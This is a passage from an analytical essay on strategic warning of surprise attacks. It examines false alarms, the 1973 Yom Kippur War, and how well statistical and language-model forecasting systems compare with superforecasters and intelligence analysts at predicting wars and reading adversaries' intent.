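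After a missed attack, people naturally want to make warning more sensitive. Betts argued that this partly defeats itself, because it causes more false alarms, and people who hear many of them pay less attention to the next alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate, A's leader would hear two or three false alarms a year and wait an average of nineteen years for an attack. If he came to ignore half of all alarms, he would act before only 45% of attacks.

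Some of that inattention is reasonable, since a 1.8% chance of attack is too low to justify full mobilisation. But a leader who gets used to ignoring such warnings may also ignore one that puts the chance at 24%. An agency could reduce the problem by stating probabilities, so that weak warnings don't make leaders less attentive to strong ones. That helps only if leaders pay attention to the numbers, and Betts blamed major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates.

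A warning that looks like a false alarm may also have been correct. Suppose B is preparing to attack, A mobilises in time, and B calls off the attack because it has lost surprise. A's leader sees only that the mobilisation was expensive and no war followed. Michael Handel, a scholar of strategic surprise, called this the paradox of the self-negating prophecy.

A warning that deters an attack also corrupts the record from which people and models learn. If half of the 90 attacks that A's system correctly flagged were deterred, the record would show 45 hits, and alarms would look half as reliable as they really were. A model trained on that record would learn to discount the signs that preceded the deterred attacks. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) counts such self-defeating predictions among the natural barriers to learning in intelligence work. However,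 an agency that raised a false alarm can also claim that its warning deterred an attack.

### Israel in 1973

In the spring of 1973, reports indicated that Egypt would attack Israel in mid-May to regain the Sinai Peninsula. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, began preparing the army for war, although the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, disagreed. No attack came that spring. On 6 October, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack before it had mobilised the reserves on which its defence depended. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

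Betts's argument has some support. He reports in a footnote that the Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May than in October, and that Elazar, having been wrong in May, complained that he could no longer argue effectively with intelligence officers. Betts learned this from Handel in a personal communication in 1977, so it is second-hand, though Handel had studied the war closely.

But lost credibility explains only part of the failure. Military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts who held this belief could judge an emergency deployment on the border to be barely more likely if Egypt and Syria were about to attack than if they were not, a likelihood ratio close to 1. The May crisis had ended without war, which must have made the belief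 look sounder.

The final estimate listed many warning signs but still rated the probability of war as low. Five of the six senior analysts working on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the estimate did not know this. A more sensitive detector would have added more signs to the list, but probably would not have changed the conclusion.

*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) reports that on 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira rated war extremely unlikely. It made sense to take this precaution at a low probability of war because it was much cheaper than mobilisation, but Even judges that it fell far short of what was needed. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that at 08:05 the next morning, hours before the attack, Israel's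 leaders met to discuss how many reservists to call up.

Handel's paradox is harder to test on the May alarm. Egypt may have dropped a planned attack because Israel got ready, postponed one for its own reasons, or never intended to attack that month. The border would have stayed quiet in all three cases, so only evidence about Egyptian decisions could show which explanation is right. Elazar lost standing without anyone waiting for that evidence.

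### Which terms AI can improve

AI has the best chance of improving the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Balakrishnan and colleagues think one of the two most promising uses of AI in strategic warning is to track conflict indicators more accurately, using more data of more kinds. A system that had learned what B's autumn exercise normally looks like might avoid raising a false alarm every October.

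The improvement is hard to check because attacks are rare. Nearly every week is quiet, so A can measure the false-alarm rate within a few years. To measure the hit rate, A needs attacks, and it would wait almost two centuries for ten of them. If the system caught nine of those ten, the true rate could still plausibly lie between about 56% and nearly 100%. Schweitzer had no attacks to work with. His office's reports correctly pointed to no hostilities, and he acknowledged that this left the method's value for predicting a war unclear.

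The 90% in A's example may well be too high. Gat's *Strategic Surprise—Always?* (2024) finds that surprise succeeded in every twentieth-century case in which an attacker attempted it, though a count of this kind could easily leave out attacks that good warning prevented.

More computing power doesn't settle which base rate to use either. A could count wars between all neighbouring states since 1945, or only wars across this border, and get very different numbers. Balakrishnan and colleagues add that researchers haven't gathered data on past conflicts systematically. An unusually bold plan may have no close precedent. Handel observed that the riskier an attack is, the less likely it seems to the victim, which makes it less risky for the attacker. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies this to Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly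 had the plan at least a year earlier, and the military dismissed it as unrealistic. A model trained on past attacks could easily make the same judgement.

Software could do much to reduce double counting. It can trace every sentence of a summary to the original report much faster than an analyst can, provided that each system along the way keeps the report's identifier.

AI cannot determine how much worse a missed attack would be than a false alarm. A model might estimate what a mobilisation would cost in lost output, but A's leader has to judge how much that matters against a lost province or five thousand dead. A system that reports only "alarm" or "no alarm" has a built-in threshold, and whoever set it in effect made that judgement for him. That person may have been an engineer who was just trying to keep the number of alerts manageable. If the system reports a probability instead, the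 leader can apply his own threshold.

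## How well machines forecast wars and other political events

A leader who wants to apply his own threshold needs a probability he can trust, and he can't judge that from a single outcome. If a system puts the chance of an attack by B at 40% and B doesn't attack, 40% may still have been a good estimate. Only a long record can show whether the system is calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 40% happen about 40% of the time. The record should also show that the system discriminates, meaning that it gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In the earlier example, a system that reported 0.1% for B every week would be well calibrated but useless, because it wouldn't discriminate.

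### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If A's lead analyst gives a 40% chance that B will attack within two months, the analyst scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if B attacks and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

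Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating. If the real chance of an event is 40%, an analyst who reports 40% will average 0.24, while one who reports 65% to get the leader's attention will average about 0.30.

### Models trained on past conflicts

Political scientists have built statistical models of conflict for decades. ViEWS, a project of Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is among the best known. It works roughly as follows:

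1. Researchers divide the world into countries, or into smaller squares on a map, and count the deaths from fighting in each one every month. The counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program.
2. They add what was known at the time about each place, such as recent violence there and next door, population, income and type of government.
3. An algorithm learns which combinations tended to precede more deaths, or fewer, some months later.
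4. The researchers enter the latest month's data, and the model produces forecasts for the months ahead.
5. When those months have passed, they compare the forecasts with the actual counts and with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing will change.

ViEWS also runs public competitions. The first asked teams to predict changes in the number of battle deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) asked for a range of possible death tolls with probabilities, because most earlier systems had given a single figure with no measure of uncertainty. The forecasts covered each country and month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams submitted them by the end of June 2024, before any model could have had data on the outcomes, and ViEWS held them until the outcomes were known, according to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024),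 which describes one of the entries.

That entry sorts countries into conditions such as peace, escalation and war, and estimates the chance that a country will move from one to another. It then simulates many possible futures and draws a death toll for each month. A peaceful country might have no deaths in 990 of 1,000 simulated futures and thousands in the other ten. A single best guess of zero would hide those ten, which are the ones a warning officer cares about.

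These models do best where people are already fighting, because recent violence strongly predicts more violence. In a 2022 paper, the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh called forecasting an outbreak after a long peace "the hard problem". Balakrishnan and colleagues make a similar point about risk scores in general in their April 2025 study, where they note that a policymaker doesn't need a model to learn that Niger is less stable than Denmark. The Uppsala data also consist mainly of civil wars. A and B are functioning states that are not fighting each other, so a model of this kind would probably give both a low score in October, regardless of what B was loading at its rail yard.

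### Raven Sentry and Rhombus Power

Balakrishnan and colleagues cite two cases to suggest how AI could help with warning. One is Raven Sentry, a tool that American forces in Afghanistan developed as their shrinking numbers left fewer people to collect intelligence. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who served there, described it in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters* in 2024. The system combined unclassified material, such as news, social media, weather and commercial satellite images, with a record of past attacks, and warned when a district or provincial centre was at high risk from the Taliban. Spahr wrote that by October 2020 it was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and worked much faster. The American withdrawal in 2021 ended the project.

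Raven Sentry's accuracy of 70% is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and the number of attacks it failed to predict. It also had an advantage that A lacks. The Taliban had attacked often for years, so the software could learn their habits, and its users soon found out whether a warning was right.

The other case comes from Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor. *US intelligence agencies' embrace of generative AI*, an Associated Press report published in The Star, states that the company used generative AI for an American government client to forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. The company's system draws on more than 5,000 streams of open-source data in 250 languages. The report doesn't name the client or cite any outside check, so the forecast remains a vendor's claim.

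Even if the claim is true, one success proves little. A correct forecast at 80% has an excellent Brier score of 0.04, but a company that watches many crises will get some of them right, and only a dated list of all its forecasts would show how many it got wrong. By late October 2021, four months before the invasion, American agencies had already told President Biden that Russia was planning a major attack, so the system's forecast may only have matched what human analysts had concluded.

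### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model can make forecasts without a table of past wars. Suppose A wants to know whether B's army will cross the border before 1 December. The leading system on ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, is made by the company Cassi AI. It would first break the question into smaller ones, such as whether B has called up reservists in other years, and write search queries for each. It would then retrieve recent material and discard anything old or irrelevant. Several language models would each reason about the remaining material and estimate a probability, and another model would review their reasoning and produce the final estimate.

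AI systems can produce forecasts very quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which a FutureSearch system was asked whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three helper agents and read sixteen websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and a list of reasons. A commander can read and dispute such reasons more easily than a statistical model's risk score, but even plausible reasons may not be what produced the number.

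### Results against the best human forecasters

The usual human standard for judging machine forecasts comes from a tournament that IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams competed on hundreds of geopolitical questions. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, called its most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* recounts a 2015 finding by Barbara Mellers and colleagues that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

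ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Software generates "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and ACLED, a database of political violence, while "market" questions come from forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Less than a year earlier, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101, where lower is better.

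"Indistinguishable" here means that the institute found no difference between a system and superforecasters beyond what chance would explain. The p-value, which is small when chance is a poor explanation, was 0.41 for Cassi's system and about 0.15 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results do not show that the systems equal superforecasters, and a longer test might find a difference.

The human scores were also two years old, as the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and estimated how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges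 that its comparison becomes less reliable with time.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by putting ten professional forecasters against the bots on fresh questions each season. It compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened. On a yes-or-no question the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of their probability divided by the professionals' probability. A score of −20 would mean, for instance, that the bots gave 50% to the actual outcome when the professionals gave it 61%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these averages for a team of the best ten bots:

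| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot. The bots did well as a team only when Metaculus picked the best ones for it, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

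The most publicised result came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth in a field of hundreds. According to Hindustan Times, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, so A should assume that B can afford something similar. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covered only four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* describes recent cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, even though it was written by a forecaster who works with an AI company, Preseen.

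Some of AI's success on market questions may come from the market prices the systems are shown. ForecastBench gives its entrants the current price, which already combines many people's forecasts. Dominus (2026) looked at the 527 forecasters on the site in August 2026 and found that, among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price they were shown. None, including the superforecasters, had convincingly beaten it. A system could therefore come close to the top by copying the price. Good Judgment notes that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Nobody has shown that the leading systems do the same, but no such price would be available in a secret or obscure crisis.

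### How accurate intelligence analysts are

Warning has long depended on intelligence analysts, but very few agencies have measured how accurate their forecasts are. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports with what happened. The forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events occurred about as often as the stated probabilities implied. The analysts were also very good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and senior analysts did this better than junior ones.

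The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because an analyst has more to lose by being confidently wrong on such questions. Mandel and Barnes found that adjusting the probabilities afterwards removed much of the underconfidence. Builders of forecasting bots now routinely make similar adjustments.

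The Canadian analysts' scores can't show whether they would beat a bot, because anybody can score well on easy questions. Both would have to answer the same questions at the same time. In the IARPA years, the Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts were compared with a prediction market in which analysts traded. That comparison is the basis for the often-repeated claim that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than analysts with access to secrets, but some of the difference may have come from better pooling. Neither ForecastBench nor Metaculus tests AI against serving analysts who can see secret reports.

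### From tournament scores to strategic warning

The Brier score is a poor guide to very rare events. About a third of the yes-or-no questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus round ended in a yes, whereas in the running example B attacks after only one week in 1,000. A program that put the chance of attack at zero every week would miss every war, yet its Brier score would average 0.001, far better than any superforecaster's on ForecastBench.

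A good detector would hardly improve on this. Suppose the system from the earlier example, which catches 90% of attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate, reported a 1.8% chance of attack after each alarm and about 0.01% in other weeks. Its average score would be 0.000984, compared with 0.000999 for a program that reported the base rate every week. The scores differ by only about 1.5%, even though the detector gives A some notice of nine attacks in ten and the base-rate program gives none. A high rank in a tournament is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the few questions that matter most for warning.

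Some methods that win tournaments could do harm here. Metaculus tells its test bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice on most questions, but it would have been bad advice in Israel in early October 1973. More than a third of the prize-winning bot makers in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament also capped their forecasts, so that one overconfident mistake could not ruin their overall score. A bot with a floor of 2% will report 2% for B even in the quietest week of the year, which is already A's threshold for mobilising.

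Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One explanation it considers is that the usual method, starting from a historical rate and adjusting slightly, works badly when a field breaks with its past. Another is that the misses are one large error, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. If the first explanation is right, forecasters could fail to warn of surprise attacks for the same reason, since these often break with the past too.

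Another difficulty is that someone has to think of the questions. Whoever writes "Will B's army cross the border before 1 December?" has already noticed B, picked the border and thought of an invasion, which is a good part of the work of warning. Tournament entrants don't have to do that work. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that advanced models can now write their own questions as well as answer them. He is describing his own industry's products, but the idea is plausible, and AI is cheap enough to ask many questions. An agency could check 500 possible attacks every week, but with a 5% false-alarm rate it would get about 25 false alarms each time.

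Live tournaments prevent models from seeing the answers, because nobody knows them yet. Epoch AI counts this among ForecastBench's strengths. But a live test of warning would take centuries to collect enough attacks by B. Replaying old crises is faster, but a language model asked to forecast October 1973 from that September's newspapers was almost certainly trained on accounts of the Yom Kippur War, and instructing it to disregard them doesn't remove that knowledge. Developers can instead use a model whose training ended before the war in question and give it only documents from the time. This test is fair, but it works only for the few wars that have begun since language models became useful.

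Tournament bots also work without intercepts or agents' reports. Their scores could therefore understate how well a model inside an agency would forecast, since it would have more evidence. They could also overstate it, because tournaments favour questions that public information can help to answer, while whether a state attacks may depend on a decision that only a few people know about.

Besides whether B will attack, A's leader needs to know what B will do if he mobilises and what it will do if he waits. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. The experts that Astral Codex Ten consulted thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters.

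Even a perfect conditional forecast could mislead A's leader. A tends to mobilise when B looks dangerous, so wars may be more common after A mobilises even if mobilising prevents some of them. The institute is studying this with the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers, unlike A's leader, can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

A defender of these systems can fairly reply that people face the same limits. No analyst has a track record on dozens of invasions by B. Superforecasters answer questions that somebody else wrote, and historians who judge old warnings already know what happened. If A is choosing between a model's draft estimate and a tired analyst's, evidence that the model forecasts about as well as skilled people is relevant, and it would be unreasonable to hold the model to a standard of proof that the analyst could never meet.

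This is a good argument for using AI alongside analysts but a weaker one for mobilising on the resulting forecast, because two forecasters can be equally accurate and both be bad at predicting wars. People also tend to make different mistakes, as the split among Israel's analysts in 1973 suggests, whereas several copies of one model would probably make the same mistake.

### The April 2025 verdict and what has changed

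In April 2025, Balakrishnan and colleagues, writing for the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Alan Turing Institute, concluded that no AI system could reliably and consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints. The main reasons they gave were that individual leaders' decisions are hard to model and that data is scarce. Weather forecasters, by contrast, have rich records, and even a cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms. Most conflict datasets held a few dozen or a few hundred cases, while Balakrishnan's team wanted tens of thousands. In some regions nobody was collecting the data.

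The study distinguished models that score a country's instability years ahead, models that forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, some months ahead, and models that predict where something will happen within days or weeks. Language models have since improved most on questions like those in the second group. When the study appeared, the best bots were losing heavily to Metaculus's professional forecasters, but by the end of 2026 the two were nearly level. The study is therefore out of date as evidence that AI can't forecast politics.

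None of the newer results tests its conclusion about flashpoints. ForecastBench's questions from ACLED typically ask whether some kind of violence in a country will exceed its recent average, which is closer to what ViEWS does than to warning of a new war. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are skewed towards the shortest forecast horizons.

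The data-scarcity argument has weakened somewhat because language models can learn about mobilisations, bluffs and surprise attacks from histories and memoirs. A model doesn't need ten thousand labelled wars to give a sensible probability for B. But A would still need many real cases to find out whether to trust that probability, and wars between states remain as rare as they were in 2025.

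## Intent, and whether it can be read from data

A's leader wants to know the intentions of the few people who could order B to attack, partly because he may still be able to change their minds.

### What counts as intent

A useful statement of intent, meaning what an adversary's leaders have decided or are disposed to do, names an action and the conditions under which they would take it. "B is hostile" names neither, while "B will seize the border province in November unless A hands it over" names both. Analysts can easily mistake several other things for intent:

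| Term | Question about B | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What could B do? | B can put twelve brigades on the border |
| Contingency plan | What is B's army ready to do if ordered? | B's general staff has a plan for seizing the province |
| General disposition | What would B's leaders like? | They believe the province is rightfully theirs |
| Resolve | What cost would they bear to get their way? | They would accept 10,000 dead for the province |
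| Intent | What have they decided, or are they disposed, to do, and when? | They will attack in November unless A gives up the province |

B could have the brigades, the plan, the grievance and the resolve, and still not intend to attack. Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard (2026) make a similar point about nuclear weapons in *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*. A state has a "first-use option" if it has developed the weapons and doctrine to detonate the first nuclear weapon in a conflict. They find little evidence that China's leaders want such an option, although some Chinese missiles would suit it. An analyst who starts from the missiles may assume the worst, and one who assumes that Chinese leaders think like his own may also go wrong. Russia's doctrine comes closer to a statement of intent because it names a condition under which the government would consider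 using nuclear weapons first, which is a large conventional war that threatens the country's existence. Even then, the doctrine leaves the decision to use them open.

Some cases fit the definition poorly. Suppose B's leader has ordered the build-up but won't decide what to do with it until December. A spy who could read the leader's thoughts in October would find no decision. The spy could report only which way the leader was leaning, and A's analysts would still have to turn that into a probability.

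B's leader might also have decided to attack only if A refuses a demand. Suppose A's analysts put the chance that A will refuse at 60%, and the chance that B will then attack at 70%. If B won't attack otherwise, the overall chance of attack is 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. This is correct but not much use to A's leader, who decides whether to refuse. He needs to know that the chance is 70% if he refuses and about zero, for now, if he gives in.

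Japan was in roughly this position before it attacked Russia in 1904. The political scientist James Fearon writes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan was willing to compromise if Russia would. The Japanese cabinet chose war after an exchange of proposals in 1903 brought no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria. In the summer of 1903, whether Japan intended to attack therefore depended largely on what the tsar would do.

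In a third case, B's leader has decided on war and told almost nobody. His colonels think they are on an exercise and tell their wives so by phone. A program that counted 500 of these calls as independent evidence against an attack would give an attack far too low a probability, because all the callers believed the same cover story.

Something like this may have happened in Russia. *The Guardian and the CIA*, razomua.media's summary of a Guardian investigation, reports that the CIA believes Vladimir Putin decided in the first half of 2020 to invade Ukraine. Only a few non-military officials knew the details, and reportedly even the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, did not. This account is second-hand and should be read with caution. It also conflates approving a plan with deciding on a war, though a leader can do the first without the second.

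### The argument that AI cannot read intent

Some of the experts whom Balakrishnan and colleagues interviewed doubted that AI would ever identify the moment when a war would break out. The case against reading intent by machine has four premises:

1. Intent exists only in the minds of a few people.
2. Those people gain by misrepresenting it.
3. There are too few past cases for a machine to learn from.
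4. Leaders can change their minds overnight.

Satellites can't show A what B's leader has decided, but A doesn't need to know what he is thinking if it can predict what his army will do. A decision to invade also can't stay among a few people for long, because somebody has to move the fuel, stock the blood and issue the maps, and each order gives A another chance to notice. If the leader hides the plan from his own officers, they can't prepare properly. This argument is strongest for a large invasion, because a missile strike or the seizure of a small island needs far fewer people and much less fuel.

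The premise about misrepresentation is stronger, and Fearon's paper explains why. Fearon asks why rational governments fight when war is costly and they should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each state $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each were certain of victory, however, each would value war at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both.

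They could avoid such a mistake by telling each other the truth about their strength and resolve, but neither has good reason to. Suppose A demanded less whenever B sounded determined to fight. B would then do best to sound determined even if it wasn't. Knowing this, A would learn nothing from B's words. A state may also hide its strength or its willingness to fight to keep the advantage of surprise or avoid looking like the aggressor.

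Fearon finds both kinds of misrepresentation in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador on 21 July that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because Germany's leaders expected Russia to say such things whether or not it would fight. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria, and avoided asking Britain directly what it would do in a war because the question might have revealed this. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time it was harder for anyone to back down.

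The same reasoning applies to B's claim that its build-up is only an exercise. B would make this claim whether or not it was preparing a surprise attack, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and hardly changes the odds. Using a language model to read a thousand such denials in the original language would therefore tell an analyst no more about B's intent than reading one.

Actions can be more informative than words if they require sacrifice. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. Such an action reveals resolve if a less determined state would not have taken it. B loses money and working days when it calls up reservists, so a machine that follows B's preparations avoids some of the problem with B's speeches.

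Even an expensive build-up may be a bluff, because a state that hopes to frighten A into concessions will also pay to make its threat convincing. One way to tell a bluff from an attack might be to look at what B hides. B needs A to notice a bluff but benefits from concealing a surprise attack, so preparations that B tries to hide should count as stronger evidence of an attack than those it displays. However, B could pretend to hide something and let A discover it, and it could aim this trick at A's software as well as its analysts. A bluff can also lead to war. Fearon points out that costly signals may raise this risk, since mobilising is often convincing because it is dangerous.

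Past wars are few, but a language model can also learn from how B's leader has spoken in public, negotiated, dismissed ministers and got through earlier crises. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose collecting such material systematically, including data on leaders' beliefs, biases, emotional responses and ways of reasoning. They also warn that some decisions are impulsive or opportunistic, and that people who mean to deceive are hard to represent in training data.

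A long record of an adversary's past behavior can mislead analysts. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, think American assessments gave too much weight to precedent before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and intervened in Syria in 2015. In both cases, the assessments underestimated Putin's willingness to take risks. More examples of his earlier caution would presumably have made the error worse.

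Prediction may also have a limit that no amount of data can remove. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), a reply to Fearon, compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. If war results from what the two sides don't know about each other, anything both sides can see should already have affected their bargaining. War then breaks out because of something they could not see, which an outside observer usually can't see either.

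This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to predict wars with near-certainty a year ahead. It is less of an obstacle to giving warning in October if B's leader decided on war in September. A may have intercepted the order without B knowing, and would then have information that played no part in the bargaining.

B's leader can change his mind overnight, but his army takes longer to get ready, so A's analysts can often work out how soon B could attack if he gave the order. That is a judgement about capability, and it gives A warning time only until B's forces are in place. After that, A might get a few hours' notice of a decision to attack. A decision not to attack is also hard to detect, because an army may stay in position for weeks after its leader has quietly called off the invasion.

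AI may still be useful despite this argument. It can't observe a leader's decision, but it can estimate behaviour from preparations and from the leader's record. However, preparations are much better evidence that an adversary could attack soon than that its leader will order an attack.

### Which signals leaders and agencies trust

People don't agree on what counts as evidence of intent either. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, compares how leaders and intelligence organisations judged their adversaries' long-term intentions. It draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Its cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

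She found that intelligence organisations relied mainly on military inventories, which they had spent years learning to count. Britain's Chiefs of Staff judged how likely Germany was to go to war largely by how far it had rearmed. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready before January 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin, also judging by readiness, reported that war was likely in the autumn of 1939, and it began then.

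Leaders paid more attention to vivid impressions, especially from meetings. Neville Chamberlain and his colleagues repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, and treated his tone and mood as evidence. Reagan's meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev were critical in changing his view of Soviet intentions. Stansfield Turner, Carter's CIA director, felt he had to allow that Carter, who had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, might understand Brezhnev better than Turner did.

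Leaders also drew different conclusions from the same costly acts. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's beliefs, but his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, still thought the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, continued to believe Soviet aims were expansionist after Gorbachev had made costly concessions. These reactions fit poorly with Fearon's theory, in which a costly signal should inform anyone who sees it.

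Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or agencies were more accurate. Her British evidence is also weaker on this point, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence, leaving the Chiefs of Staff to concentrate on military matters. But she found circular reasoning in the American estimates, which matters for any machine trained on them. The agencies used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, then inferred Soviet intentions from those estimates.

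A language model could pick up either habit. Public text contains far more speeches, memoirs and news stories than tables of brigades, and memoirs are full of leaders' impressions of one another. Training on this material might lead a model to give too much weight to a vivid anecdote, or to dismiss every private assurance, since historians write more about the ones that leaders broke. But an agency would also give the model its own reports on B, which probably contain a great deal about B's army and could push the model back towards counting.

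These are guesses, but A could easily test them. It could give a model the same file on B with and without a private assurance from B's leader, and compare the model's estimates of the probability of attack. It could then vary the number of brigades in the file and compare again. A's analysts would want to know if a warm conversation reported at third hand changed the estimate more than four extra brigades did.

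Bick and Potter argue that agencies should take leaders' public statements more seriously, because many leaders now face weaker institutional constraints. A language model could help, since it can compare every speech a leader has given and detect when he begins to dwell on past humiliations. But they think statements are a much better guide to long-term aims than to imminent plans. Putin assured President Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and days before invading Ukraine he told the German chancellor Olaf Scholz that he would pull back troops. Estimates based only on a model's analysis of speeches might therefore be accurate about a leader's general disposition but badly wrong about what he will do in the next week.

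### The Russian build-up of 2021–22

The months before that invasion are a fairly good test, because allied governments saw the same Russian forces gather around Ukraine and disagreed about their purpose. The CIA and MI6 concluded that Russia would invade, while European services refused to believe it, according to a Guardian account based on interviews with more than 100 insiders and reprinted by Taipei Times (2026). Many European officials could not accept that a full-scale war was possible in twenty-first-century Europe, according to a summary by NDTV, and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was also sceptical.

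The Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva reported that President Macron of France and Scholz still believed in February that they could dissuade Putin, and that both visited Moscow to try. They treated his intent as conditional. The invasion doesn't show whether he had already decided irrevocably or would have accepted terms that nobody was willing to offer.

The build-up alone did not convince the Americans either. Bick and Potter write that American agencies reached their conclusion only after obtaining specific intelligence on Moscow's plans. Earlier signs, including Putin's summer 2021 essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians, had caused alarm but had not persuaded analysts that an invasion was imminent. Software that counted Russian vehicles more accurately would not have settled the disagreement.

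The sceptics' doubts rested on reasoning as well as prejudice. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously expensive and that Russia had other options. The war did turn out to be extremely expensive, but the mistake was to assume that Putin expected this. Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard write that he and his circle thought the war would be short and victorious.

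The CIA and MI6 also expected a swift Russian victory, so they were wrong about the war's outcome but may have been closer to Putin's own expectations. To judge B's intent, A therefore has to estimate what B's leader believes his army can do, which may be very different from what it can actually do. A model that calculated B's true chances perfectly could fail to predict an attack because those chances were poor.

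### Simulated leaders

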